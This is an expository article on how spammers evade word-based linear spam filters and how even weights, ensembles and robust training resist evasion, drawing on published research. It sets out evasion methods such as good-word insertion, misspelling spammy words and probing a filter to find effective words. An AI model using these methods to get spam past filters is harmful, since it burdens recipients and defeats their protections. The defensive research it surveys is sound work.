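# Classifier ensembles and evenly spread word weights as defences against spam filter evasion

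## How word-based spam filters decide, and how a few words can change the verdict

A spam filter sorts incoming email into legitimate mail and unsolicited bulk mail, or spam. Since the late 1990s, many filters have been trained on large collections of messages already labelled as spam or legitimate. A learning algorithm learns which words are associated with each label. These filters work well on mail that resembles the training messages, but spammers rewrite their messages to get through. If a filter's decision depends on a few words, spammers need to change only a few words to evade it.

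From the mid-2000s, researchers tried to prevent this by spreading the filter's weight over many words, so that a few could not decide the verdict. Some changed how a single filter learns, while others trained many classifiers and combined them. Understanding either approach requires knowing the arithmetic inside the filter, which is simple.

### From words to a verdict

The filter first turns a message into a long list of yes/no features, each usually recording whether a given word occurs in the message. The result is a row of ones and zeros, nearly all of them zeros. Word order is lost, and most of the designs discussed here also ignore repetition. SpamBayes and DSPAM, two filters of the period, ignored repeated words, but POPFile counted them, and Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) showed how a spammer could exploit the counting. With yes/no features, repeating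 a word has no further effect, so a spammer who wants more effect has to find more words.

A linear filter gives every feature a weight, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the features it finds and calls the message spam if the sum reaches a threshold. If x₁ is 1 when the first word occurs and 0 when it does not, and w₁ is the weight of that word, the verdict is spam when

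w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t

where n is the number of features and t the threshold. Naive Bayes, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine all produce filters of this form and differ only in how they choose the weights. Naive Bayes treats the words as independent of one another within each class, and weights a word by the logarithm of how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. Logistic regression, also known as maximum entropy in the text-classification literature, chooses all the weights together so as to make the labels of the training messages as probable as possible. The support vector machine looks for the weights that leave the widest gap between the two classes, with some allowance for errors.

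Suppose a filter trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages receives the message "Cheap pills, order now" (the figures here are invented). "Pills" occurs in 200 of the spam messages and 2 of the legitimate ones, a ratio of 100, whose natural logarithm is 4.6. "Cheap" occurs in 150 and 15, which gives 2.3. "Order" occurs in 120 and 60, which gives 0.7, and "now" is equally common in both, which gives 0. Apart from a small correction for words the message lacks, the naive Bayes score is the sum of these values, 7.6. With a threshold of 4, the filter blocks the message.

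The word "pills" contributes three-fifths of that total because it is the best evidence in the message, not because training went wrong. A filter that gave it less weight would probably do worse on mail like that in the collection. Logistic regression produces a similar concentration for a different reason. Once a large weight on "pills" classifies most of the drug advertisements correctly, few errors remain for weaker words in the same messages to correct, so their weights stay small.

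SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that is still maintained, applies the same arithmetic to several hundred yes/no tests for signs such as a telltale phrase, a malformed header or a suspicious result from a learned word filter. SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains that the filter adds the scores of all matching tests and declares the message spam if the total reaches a required score, 5.0 by default. The developers obtain the scores from a learning algorithm and then adjust them by hand.

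### Two ways to lower the sum

A spammer can lower a message's total in a linear filter by removing positive weights or adding negative ones. Bad-word obfuscation means misspelling or removing words typical of spam so that their weights are not counted. If the spammer writes "p1lls", a string absent from the training collection, the filter has no weight for it, the total drops from 7.6 to 3.0, and the message gets through. Good-word insertion means adding words typical of legitimate mail. If "meeting" occurs in 4 of the spam messages and 200 of the legitimate ones, its weight is −3.9. Adding that one word and leaving "pills" unchanged lowers the total from 7.6 to 3.7, which also gets the message through.

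Spammers can obfuscate only as many bad words as the message contains, and the customer must still be able to read the offer. Inserting good words has no such limit. Spammers usually place them at the beginning or end of the message (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008, *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*), so the advertisement stays legible.

Neither attack changes the filter itself. Other attacks corrupt the mail a filter trains on. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. Spreading the weights is a defence against evasion, but it does not necessarily help against corrupted training data.

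### What the spammer knows, and how many words he needs

The number of words that a spammer must change depends heavily on what he knows about the filter. A full-knowledge attacker knows the features, the weights and the threshold, and his best attack on a linear filter is simple. He goes through the features from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, deleting each spammy word that the message contains and adding each good word that it lacks, until the sum falls below the threshold. No other choice of words evades the filter with fewer changes, so an attacker who knows less must change at least as many.

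An attacker with partial knowledge has a fair idea of which words matter. He may have learned this by reading ordinary mail, sending test messages to the filter, or training a surrogate (his own copy of the filter) on similar mail. An attacker with no knowledge has to guess which words to use.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Daniel Lowd of the University of Washington and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research measured much of this range. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Each filter had just under 290,000 features and a threshold at which it blocked 10% of legitimate mail. From the average weight of the words on each attack list, they estimated how many good words would bring the median blocked spam message below the threshold, and so let half of the blocked spam through.

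| What the spammer adds | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | no number suffices | no number suffices |
| The commonest words of English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words much commoner in ordinary English than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| The first good words found by probing the filter | 59 (3,083 test messages) | 20 (4,262 test messages) |
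| The best good words found by probing the filter | 29 (61,982 test messages) | 9 (68,987 test messages) |

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam on average, probably because so much spam at the time already contained them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) took the study to show that adding random or common words without access to the filter did not work against naive Bayes. That reading is fair but leaves out the more damaging result. A spammer who compared word frequencies in newswire articles with those in a public archive of spam needed only 112 words against naive Bayes, without sending the filter any test messages.

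Probing brought the number down much further. The spammer starts with a message that the filter accepts and changes it word by word into one that it blocks, stopping when a single word changes the verdict. He now has a message that is only just spam. He then adds dictionary words to it one at a time, and any word that gets it accepted is a good word. A version that needs more test messages also ranks the good words by testing them against spammy words of different strengths. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on the target. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails through, but thought 10,000 might be too many for a filter that guards 1,000 accounts. The spammer also needs an account behind the filter, which he may not be able to get.

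Hiding the weights does not help much against a spammer who has such an account. Lowd and Meek's companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, proves that an attacker who sees only the verdicts of a linear filter with yes/no features can always find a disguise that takes at most twice the minimum number of changes, and that the number of test messages he needs grows only polynomially. He starts with any message the filter accepts and treats its differences from his spam as a list of changes. He then undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, wherever the filter still accepts the result. When he can do neither, his disguise is within the factor-of-two bound.

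Before any attack, logistic regression was the better filter, missing 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes. But the strongest attack needed only 9 words to beat it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes, because logistic regression gave more weight to individual words. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message was 1 above the threshold. On that scale, the most negative weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the logistic regression filter, where a single word could therefore move that message nearly two-thirds of the way to the threshold. When they retrained logistic regression with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes, and they expected even stronger penalties to reduce accuracy on ordinary mail. Accuracy before an attack was evidently a poor guide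 to accuracy under attack. Weight evenness, the degree to which a filter spreads its weight over its features, looked like a better guide.

Lowd and Meek's own remedy was frequent retraining. In a small experiment, probing attacks got between 63% and almost 100% of previously blocked spam past the original filters. After retraining on examples of the attacked messages, both filters caught about as much spam as they had before the attacks. The recovery depends on retraining the filter faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek said they assumed "(and hope!)" was possible.

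The exact counts should be treated with caution because they come from spring 2004 mail that users sometimes mislabelled, and from filters set to block more legitimate mail than most people would accept. At a 5% blocking rate for legitimate mail, the filters were even more vulnerable. The same weakness appeared outside Hotmail and in other algorithms. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a 2005 evaluation by Webb and others on about a million messages, in which four filters, including a support vector machine, reached up to 98% accuracy on normal mail but fell to between 50% and 75% on spam mixed with passages from legitimate messages.

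### Combining classifiers

An ensemble, called a "multiple classifier system" in older literature, is a set of classifiers whose outputs are combined into one verdict by a vote or an average. Combining identical classifiers is pointless, so the standard methods use randomness to make them differ.

Bagging varies the training messages by training each member of the ensemble on a random sample of them, drawn with replacement and equal in size to the original set, so some messages appear several times and others not at all. Breiman (1996) introduced the method in *Bagging Predictors* and found that it cut the error rate of classification trees, which reach a decision through a chain of questions, by between 6% and 77%, depending on the data. He argued that bagging helps when small changes in the training data produce very different classifiers, because averaging cancels much of that variation.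 Bagging more stable classifiers helps little and can make them slightly worse. He counted linear regression on all the available variables as fairly stable, which is a reason not to expect bagging to make linear filters much more accurate.

In *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, Ho (1998) trained each tree on all the examples but only a random subset of the features, holding the rest at a constant value. In her main comparison, each tree used half the features. Forests of up to 100 trees beat single trees on all four of her public data sets.

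Breiman and Ho wanted better accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data. In their experiments, nobody altered the test cases to get them misclassified. Any protection their methods give against spammers is a side effect and needs separate evidence. Averaging the scores of several linear filters gives another linear filter, whose weight for each word is the average of the individual filters' weights for that word. The spammer still faces a single weighted sum, so any protection in the linear case must come from the changed weights.

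### Measuring the damage

A spam filter can let spam through or block legitimate mail, and the second mistake is worse. A reader can delete spam in a moment, but may never see a legitimate message sent to the spam folder because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, the typical user rarely if ever looks there. Catching more spam therefore does little good if it means blocking more legitimate mail.

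Raising or lowering the threshold trades one mistake against the other, and a filter tested at a single threshold may look good or bad by accident. Much of the work on evenly weighted filters instead reports AUC10%. One plots the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail blocked, for every possible threshold, and takes the area under the curve only as far as a blocking rate of 10%:

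AUC10% = ∫ TP(FP) dFP, for FP from 0 to 0.1

Here FP is the share of legitimate mail blocked and TP(FP) is the share of spam caught at that rate. The maximum score is 0.1, for a filter that catches all spam without blocking any legitimate mail. A filter that catches 80% of spam at every FP in the range scores 0.08, and one that decides at random scores 0.005. Because the spammer alters only his own messages, the threshold for each FP stays the same, and any fall in AUC10% comes from spam that now gets through. AUC10% averages over the whole range, so two filters with the same score may differ a good deal at the very low FP a mail provider would want.

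Testers usually plot AUC10% against attack strength, the largest number of features that the attacker may change in one message. If one filter's curve starts to fall at a higher attack strength than another's, the spammer has to change more words to do the same damage. The curve doesn't measure how hard those changes are to make. Lowd and Meek considered a thousand extra words a serious burden on a message, but a program can easily append thirty to every copy it sends. To judge even weights and ensembles, we need to know how many more words a spammer must change and whether the difference matters to him.

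## Why even weights should force a spammer to change more words

Anyone who knows the weights of a linear filter can calculate the fewest words a spammer must change to get a given message past it. This calculation shows why even weights should force a spammer to change more words, and it also shows several situations in which that argument fails.

### The cheapest attack

Let s be the score of a spam message, the sum of the weights of the features it contains, and let t be the threshold. Changing one feature moves the score by the absolute value of its weight. A feature is usable for the spammer only if changing it lowers the score, so it must be a spammy word that the message contains or a good word that it lacks.

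Because the score is a plain sum, each change has the same effect on it whatever other changes the attacker makes. So a full-knowledge attacker with k changes can do no better than to change the k usable features with the largest absolute weights. The attacker can turn any other choice of at most k changes into this one without ever raising the score, by dropping any change that raises it, swapping each remaining feature from outside the top k for an unused one from inside, and then adding any of the top k still missing. The original choice therefore cannot have been better.

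The smallest number of changes that evades the filter is the smallest k for which the k largest absolute values among the usable weights add up to more than s − t, the margin by which the message's score exceeds the threshold. No other set of k changes would lower the score by more.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) simulate their worst-case attack this way in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, up to a permitted number of changes per message. Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis derive the corresponding rule for an attacker who can only delete words, in a chapter of *Dataset Shift*, edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008). The most damaging K deletions remove the K words that contribute most to the score, so they want no single feature to carry too much weight, however informative it looked in training. They concede that real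 spammers may not know the details of the filter, but a filter that withstands the worst K deletions also withstands any other K deletions.

The rule assumes that every change has the same cost. Lowd and Meek use a more general model, in which each feature has its own cost and the attacker minimizes the total. A spammer who sells pills would put a high cost on removing the word "pills" and a low one on adding "meeting". He would look for changes that lower the spam score a lot per unit of cost. Finding the exact optimum becomes a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs indivisible items of different sizes and values, so going through the features in order of weight may give the wrong answer. The arithmetic below assumes equal costs.

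### A score for evenness

Since the cheapest attack uses the largest weights first, a filter looks exposed when a few weights hold most of the total. For this reason Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed spreading the weights as evenly as possible, and they introduced a curve that records how concentrated the weights are. Sort the n weights by absolute value, so that |w₍₁₎| is the largest and |w₍ₙ₎| the smallest. Then

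F(k) = (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍ₖ₎|) / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

is the share of the total absolute weight that the k largest weights hold. If all the weights are equal, F(k) = k/n. If one weight holds everything, F(k) = 1 for every k. Biggio and colleagues condensed the curve into a single number,

E = (2/(n − 1)) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

which is 0 when all the weight is on one feature and 1 when every feature has the same absolute weight. Readers who know the Gini coefficient from income statistics will recognize 1 − E as that coefficient, apart from a factor of n/(n − 1).

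Suppose a message has ten spammy words that score 10 in total, the threshold is 5, and, for now, the filter has no other features. In a concentrated filter, two of the words weigh 4 and 3, and the other eight weigh 0.375 each. F(1) is 0.4, F(2) is 0.7, and F then rises by 0.0375 per word until it reaches 1. The ten values add up to 8.05, so E = (2/9) × (10 − 8.05), or about 0.43. Deleting the word that weighs 4 lowers the score to 6, and also deleting the word that weighs 3 lowers it to 3, which lets the message through.

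Now let each of the ten words weigh 1, so that E = 1. Five deletions leave a score of exactly 5, which still counts as spam, so the spammer needs six. Both filters gave the message the same score before the attack, but the spammer has to change three times as many words to evade the one with even weights.

### Even filters that are easy to beat

That comparison favours the even filter only because the message kept its score of 10. If each of the ten words weighs 0.6, the message scores 6, and two deletions bring it down to 4.8, below the threshold. E is still 1 because it depends only on the ratios between the weights, not on the threshold. If the threshold were also multiplied by 0.6, it would be 3, and the spammer would need six deletions again. A moderately uneven filter can also beat a perfectly even one, as the second row here shows.

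| Weights of the ten words | E | Score, against a threshold of 5 | Largest weight | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3 and eight of 0.375 | 0.43 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 2, 2 and eight of 0.75 | 0.78 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| ten of 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| ten of 0.6 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 2 |

A simple bound explains most of this pattern. No single change can lower the score by more than M, the largest absolute weight in the filter, so the spammer needs more than (s − t)/M changes. For the four rows, the bound gives at least 2, 3, 6 and 2 changes, close to the true numbers. A message is well protected when its margin, s − t, is large compared with M, so flattening the weights helps only if it does not remove too much of the margin.

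Evening out the weights may well raise the threshold, because the operator sets it according to how much legitimate mail he is willing to block. In the invented training collection described earlier, "order" was thirty times as common in legitimate mail as "pills", so moving weight from "pills" to "order" raises the scores of many legitimate messages. The operator must then raise the threshold to avoid blocking more of them, and the margins of spam messages shrink. Biggio and colleagues therefore warn that even weights may reduce accuracy on mail that nobody has manipulated, so a designer may have to trade that accuracy against resistance to evasion.

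A filter can have nearly even weights overall and still be vulnerable to a single good word. Suppose it has a hundred spammy words that weigh 1 each and one good word that weighs −6. With these 101 features, E is 0.95, close to perfect. But a message that contains ten of the spammy words scores 10, and a spammer can lower that to 4 by inserting the one good word. E summarizes all the weights, so it can be high even when one word has a weight large enough to exploit. If the filter instead had a hundred good words that weigh −1 each, he would need six changes to lower the score as much. He could still make all six by inserting good words, without altering the advertisement itself. Even weights increase the number of good words he has to append, but don't limit how many he can append.

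A spammer cannot exploit every large weight. A weight of 4 on "casino" does not help him if his message sells pills, because he has no such word to delete. He also gains nothing by adding a good word that his message already contains. The text filters that Biggio and colleagues trained had 20,000 features each, and a typical email contains only a small fraction of that number of words, so a spammer cannot exploit most of the positive weights in any one message. An uneven filter may therefore be safer than its E suggests.

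Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, ran into a related difficulty with a detector of malicious PDF files. They assumed an attacker who could add keywords to a file but could not remove any, since removing them might break it. One of their classifiers had less even weights than a standard support vector machine and still held up better under attack. They explained this by pointing out that their evenness score allows for every kind of change, whereas the simulated attacker could make only additions. (They used a different formula, the sum of the absolute weights divided by n times the largest one, which gives 0.25 for the concentrated filter above.)

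Hardness of evasion avoids these problems because it is measured on actual messages. It is the smallest number of changes that gets a spam message past the actual threshold, averaged over the messages. E is much easier to compute because it requires just the weights, but only experiments can show how well it predicts hardness in real filters.

### Penalizing the largest weight

Training a filter to keep its margins wide and its largest weight small raises the ratio (s − t)/M. Regularization works along these lines by adding a penalty on the size of the weights to the training errors and minimizing the total. Lowd and Meek's stronger penalty on large weights was one example. Several penalties are in common use, and robust optimization, a method for finding the choice with the best worst case, helps match the penalty to the attacker.

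Suppose an attacker may change the features of a message by amounts δ₁, …, δₙ whose absolute values add up to at most c. The most by which he can lower the score is

|w₁||δ₁| + … + |wₙ||δₙ| ≤ M × (|δ₁| + … + |δₙ|) ≤ cM

If the features can take any value, the spammer reaches this limit by using his whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. A yes/no feature cannot move by more than 1, so a spammer who may change c words can lower the score by at most the sum of the c largest usable weights. Against the concentrated filter, two deletions lower the score by 7, compared with a limit cM of 8, and ten lower it by 10, compared with a limit of 40. The limit always holds, but it becomes very pessimistic as the number of changes grows.

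Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, extended the argument from one message to the whole of training. The support vector machine measures errors by the hinge loss. A message adds nothing to the loss if it lies on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1, and otherwise it adds the amount by which it falls short of that. Xu and colleagues let an adversary disturb the training messages, with a total budget c for all of them together, and asked which weights minimize the loss after the worst disturbance. For a budget that counts absolute changes, as above, their theorem gives

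worst-case total loss = ordinary total loss + cM

for any choice of weights. Training against this adversary is therefore the same problem as ordinary training with a penalty on the largest weight.

The proof first shows that the adversary can raise the total loss over all the messages by at most cM. Disturbing a message by a given amount moves its score by at most M times that amount, and its loss rises by no more than its score moves. The adversary can achieve the full cM if no linear filter separates the training messages perfectly. In that case, whatever the weights, at least one message lies on the wrong side of the threshold, and moving its score further in the wrong direction raises its loss by the same amount. The adversary uses his entire budget on that message, changing only the feature with the largest weight.

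If some filter separates the training messages, which is easily possible when words outnumber messages, the second half of the proof can fail. The first half still holds, so the penalized loss is an upper limit on the damage. The shared budget is a more serious mismatch with spam, because a spammer can disguise every message he sends without dividing one allowance among them. Xu and colleagues calculate that a separate budget for each of m messages could mean a penalty as large as mcM, and they reject this as overly conservative. That is probably true for random noise, but separate budgets describe a spammer rather well. However, their adversary may also tamper with legitimate mail, which a spammer cannot do. The theorem is a good reason to choose this kind of penalty, but it gives less guidance on the penalty's strength, which a designer would have to set by testing.

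The penalty also tends to even out the weights. Raising a weight that is below M leaves the penalty unchanged, so the algorithm can raise the weights of weaker words up to M wherever this reduces the errors even slightly. According to Demontis and colleagues, a strong penalty of this kind tends to give all the weights the same small absolute value. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights has the opposite effect. Ten words that weigh 1 each have the same sum as one word that weighs 10, so spreading the weight does not lower the penalty, and the algorithm tends to rely on the best few words and set many other weights to zero. The standard support vector machine penalizes the sum of the squared weights. This discourages large weights (ten weights of 1 add 10 to the sum, while one weight of 10 adds 100) but does not push them all to a common level.

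The best penalty depends on the kind of attack. Demontis and colleagues distinguish sparse attacks, which change a few features a lot, from dense attacks, which change many features a little. On a photograph, a sparse attack looks like scattered black and white specks and a dense one like a slight blur. Penalizing the largest weight is the right response to an attacker whose total absolute change is limited, because he would concentrate on the feature with that weight. It does not help against an attacker who can move every feature by the same small amount. He lowers the score by that amount times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 10 for both the concentrated filter and the filter with ten weights of 1. Shifting every feature by 0.5 would therefore lower either filter's score by 5 points. The right response to this attack is to penalize the sum of the absolute weights, but that penalty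 makes weights uneven.

Attacks on spam filters with yes/no features are sparse, because a word is either in the message or not and the spammer prefers to change few words. The argument for even weights does not necessarily apply to detectors whose features an attacker can all change slightly at once.

Globerson and Roweis (2006) accept that regularization spreads the weight more evenly but consider it "very generic", because it cannot adapt the protection to the particular classification task. They prefer to build the attack into training.

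### Averaged linear filters are one linear filter

Kolcz and Teo also proposed evening out weights with an ensemble. As Biggio and colleagues describe it, the ensemble averages the scores of L linear filters, each trained on the same messages but with a different random subset of the words. This is very close to Ho's random subspace method, with linear filters in place of decision trees.

Write wᵢ(j) for the weight of word i in member j of the ensemble, and set it to 0 if that member does not use the word. The average score of a message is

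(1/L) × Σⱼ Σᵢ wᵢ(j)xᵢ = Σᵢ [(1/L) × Σⱼ wᵢ(j)] xᵢ

because one can add up a table of numbers by rows or by columns and get the same total. The expression in square brackets is the average weight of word i, which confirms that the ensemble is a single linear filter. If its members have different thresholds, its threshold is their average. The ensemble takes no more computation to run than one of its members.

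The proof for the attack with the fewest changes also applies to this filter as it stands. An attacker with full knowledge of the filter can average the members' weights, sort the averages and find exactly how many changes he needs. His attack can succeed even if some members still classify the message as spam.

It also follows that averaging cannot produce a new kind of filter. Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006), in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, make the same point about one of their methods of combining models. Ordinary training on all the features could, in principle, have arrived at the same weights. If averaging helps, it does so by producing weights that ordinary training would not have chosen.

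This argument requires the ensemble to average its members' scores. Suppose three members place a message 5 points above, 1 point below and 1 point below their thresholds. The average is 1 point above, so an averaging ensemble blocks the message, but a majority vote lets it through. A vote is not a weighted sum of words, and the existing guarantees for voting ensembles rely on different reasoning. Averaging the members' spam probabilities doesn't produce a weighted sum of words either, because a probability is not a linear function of the score.

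If the ratio of a message's margin to the largest weight is at least 5 in every member of an ensemble, it is also at least 5 in the averaged filter. This is because the message's margin under the averaged filter is the average of its margins under the members, while the largest averaged weight is at most the average of the members' largest weights. However, this guarantee only compares the ensemble with its own members, each of which uses only some of the words. It does not establish whether the ensemble beats a single filter trained on all the words, which is the comparison a designer cares about.

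### Why weak words should gain weight

The hope that averaging evens out the weights rests on the effect already described for logistic regression, in which a large weight on one strong word keeps the weights of weaker words small. Sutton and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the weaker features are, together, just as informative as the strong ones. They give the example of a neural network that learned to steer a vehicle along a dirt road. During training, a ditch was always on the right, and the network came to rely on it. When the vehicle drove back with the ditch on its left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other, although the network also had features that detected the sides of the road.

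They reproduced the effect with artificial data. Ten weak variables together determined the probability of each label, and an eleventh, strong variable was a multiple of their sum with a little noise added. They trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples and then removed the eleventh variable from the test data. This did no harm when that variable had been only weakly informative, but when it had been highly informative, the classifier did much worse without it, even though the ten weak variables still carried the same information. A spammer who misspells "pills" similarly removes a strong variable that the filter may rely on.

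Leaving the strong word out of some members should counteract this. In an invented example, a filter trained on both words gives "pills" a weight of 4 and "pharmacy" only 0.5, because the two usually occur in the same messages. A member without "pills" has to rely on "pharmacy" and might give it a weight of 3, while a member without "pharmacy" might give "pills" 4.2. Averaging the two members gives 2.1 for "pills" and 1.5 for "pharmacy". The weight of "pills" is then 1.4 times that of "pharmacy", down from 8 times.

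With random subsets, this separation depends on chance. If each member uses half of the words, about half of the members that include "pharmacy" will lack "pills". But if five strong words all overshadow "pharmacy", only about one in 32 of those members will lack all five. If each member uses 80% of the words, only about one in 3,000 will. Smaller subsets separate the words better, but they give each member less evidence.

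Sutton and colleagues chose two overlapping groups of features by hand, trained a model on each, and combined the models. On F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, the combination scored 86.61% at finding names in newswire text, against 85.45% for a single model with all the features. For noun phrases, the scores were 94.77% and 94.34%. These gains support the account of how strong features swamp weak ones, but they don't show that combining models protects against an attacker, because nobody had altered the text to mislead the models.

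The effect cannot occur with some learning algorithms, such as naive Bayes, which computes each word's weight from the counts of that word alone. "Pharmacy" therefore gets the same weight whether or not "pills" is in the subset. Averaging then multiplies each weight by the share of ensemble members that use the word. These shares are nearly equal in a large ensemble, so averaging does not make the weights more even.

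The argument for bagging is weaker. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the training messages, and Biggio and colleagues suggest that this may lower the average weight of the strongest words and raise that of the weakest. A word that occurs in 200 training messages will occur about 200 times in nearly every resample, so the effect should appear mainly in words that few messages contain. Biggio and colleagues offer their suggestion only as an intuition, and they regard Kolcz and Teo's case for random subsets of words as also based on intuition, with some experimental support. They found existing theories of bagging very hard to apply to the weights of linear filters, so they trained the ensembles and measured E.

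## Training a single filter to spread its weight, and how such filters fared in tests

A designer can spread a filter's weight without an ensemble by changing how a single filter learns. One method is to simulate a spammer's attacks on the training messages, so that the filter learns not to depend on words that may go missing. Others are to shrink the strongest features before training, or to penalize or cap the largest weight. Researchers tried all of these between 2006 and 2017. The methods usually helped against simulated attacks, but there is less evidence on email than the number of methods suggests.

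### Learning to do without the best words

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a classifier against an adversary who deletes the K most useful features from every example, which for a spam filter means the K most useful words in every message. They started from the support vector machine and its hinge loss, which charges for every message whose margin is below 1. (Legitimate messages have a margin too, the distance by which they score below the threshold.) Globerson and Roweis charge the loss on the margin that remains after the worst deletion. If mᵢ is the margin of message i, and dᵢ is the amount of margin it loses when the adversary deletes the K words that contribute most to it, the algorithm chooses the weights that minimize

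½(w₁² + … + wₙ²) + C × Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ + dᵢ)

The sum runs over all training messages, and the constant C sets how much errors count relative to the size of the weights. If K is 0, every dᵢ is 0 and the formula reduces to the standard support vector machine. Game theorists call this a minimax problem, because the designer minimizes a loss that the adversary maximizes.

With weights of 4.6 for "pills", 2.3 for "cheap" and 0.7 for "order", the earlier message "Cheap pills, order now" scores 7.6 against a threshold of 4. Its margin is 3.6, so its loss in ordinary training is zero. An adversary with K = 1 deletes "pills", which lowers the margin to −1 and raises the loss to 2. If the three weights were 2.6, 2.5 and 2.5, the message would still score 7.6, but the worst deletion would leave a margin of 1 and no loss. Training against the adversary therefore favours the more even weights, provided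 they do not cause too many errors on other messages.

Trying out every possible deletion would be hopeless, since one can choose ten words from a message of 200 in more than 10¹⁶ ways. For fixed weights there is no need to, because the K largest contributions are easy to find. But the weights change during training, and the ranking of the words changes with them. Globerson and Roweis got round this with linear programming duality, which replaces a maximum with an equivalent minimum. The lost margin dᵢ equals the smallest possible value of

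Kz + v₁ + … + vₙ

where no vⱼ may be negative and z + vⱼ must be at least as large as the contribution of word j. The best choice of z is the Kth largest contribution, and vⱼ is then the amount, if any, by which word j exceeds it. With K = 2 and the contributions 4.6, 2.3 and 0.7, z is 2.3 and the only v above zero is also 2.3. The total is 2 × 2.3 + 2.3 = 6.9, the same as 4.6 + 2.3.

Now both parts of the problem are minimizations, so the designer can solve them together as a quadratic program, which has a squared objective and linear constraints. Standard software can find the best solution, but the program is large. Its number of variables grows with the number of messages times the number of features, whereas in a standard support vector machine it grows only with their sum. Globerson and Roweis considered the method feasible for about a thousand messages and a thousand features.

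Unlike a spammer, their adversary cannot insert good words, and he also deletes words from legitimate mail. Training against those deletions may partly make up for the lack of insertions. If the filter must still recognize a legitimate message that has lost its K best good words, it cannot rely on one or two of them, so it has to spread its negative weight as well. That should leave a spammer with fewer very strong good words to insert.

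In the book edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis report tests of this method, including one on a full-sized vocabulary. They first trained it to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, using 50 images of each digit, and then removed up to 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image. The pixels were removed at random, not chosen by an attacker. As more were removed, errors increased more slowly than with a standard support vector machine. The best value of K was well below the number of missing pixels, evidently because training for the worst K deletions also prepares a classifier for many more random ones. For example, in telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing, the error stopped falling at a K of 25.

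For email they replaced the quadratic program with a procedure that works in rounds. Each round finds the worst deletions for the current weights, uses them to tighten a lower bound on the loss, and picks new weights that minimize the bound plus the penalty. The time per round grows in proportion to the size of the data, and a few hundred rounds were enough. They trained on 4,000 emails from one inbox, with a vocabulary of 206,908 words, and tested on 7,500 emails from three other inboxes. The new method, with K set to 14 using separate tuning data, classified 86.63% of the test mail correctly, compared with 77.20% for the standard support vector machine. The area under the whole curve of spam caught against legitimate mail blocked rose from 90.02% to 94.03% of its maximum.

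That is about two-fifths fewer errors, but nobody had altered the test mail. Words that identify spam in one person's inbox may be rare in another's, and a filter that relies on more words is less affected by the difference. The test shows that the method need not reduce accuracy on unaltered mail and can increase it when the training mail is a poor match, but it did not measure how many words a spammer would have to change. Globerson and his co-authors expected the method to reduce accuracy where the training set is large or nothing is missing from the test messages, and advised using K = 0 if that gives fewer errors on held-out mail.

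### Making some words more expensive to attack

In *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) gave each feature an importance value and let the adversary delete any set of features whose total importance did not exceed a limit N. If all the values are 1, N is the most features the adversary can delete. If "pills" has a value of 5 and "order" a value of 1, deleting "pills" counts as much toward the limit as deleting five words like "order".

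They also changed the penalty. Globerson and Roweis had kept the squared penalty of the standard support vector machine. Dekel and colleagues instead capped the absolute value of every weight. Within that cap, training looks for weights that keep a margin of at least

V(J)/P

for every set J of features that the adversary might leave in place. V(J) is the total importance of the features in J, and P is the total importance of all features minus N, the least that can survive. With 100 features of importance 1 and a budget of 20, a message needs a margin of 1 when 80 features remain and of 1.25 when nobody has deleted any. Training minimizes the average shortfall. The cap limits the largest weight while the training pushes up the margin that survives an attack, so the method works on both parts of the ratio of margin to largest weight that governs the cheapest evasion.

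The full problem has a separate constraint for every possible deletion. Dekel and colleagues used duality, much as Globerson and Roweis had, to reduce it to a linear program of manageable size. The reduction is exact if every importance value is 0 or 1 and otherwise introduces a bounded error. The time to solve the linear program still grows with the square of the number of features, which is a drawback for a filter with 200,000 words.

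Their second algorithm is a modified perceptron, a simple learner that processes the training messages one at a time. For each message, it hides the features whose absence would do the most damage. If the remaining margin is too small, it shifts the weights of the remaining features slightly in the right direction and cuts back any weight that exceeds the cap. The finished filter uses each weight's average over the course of training. This version needs very little memory, whereas the linear program required a server with 16 gigabytes for a collection of 70,000 digit images.

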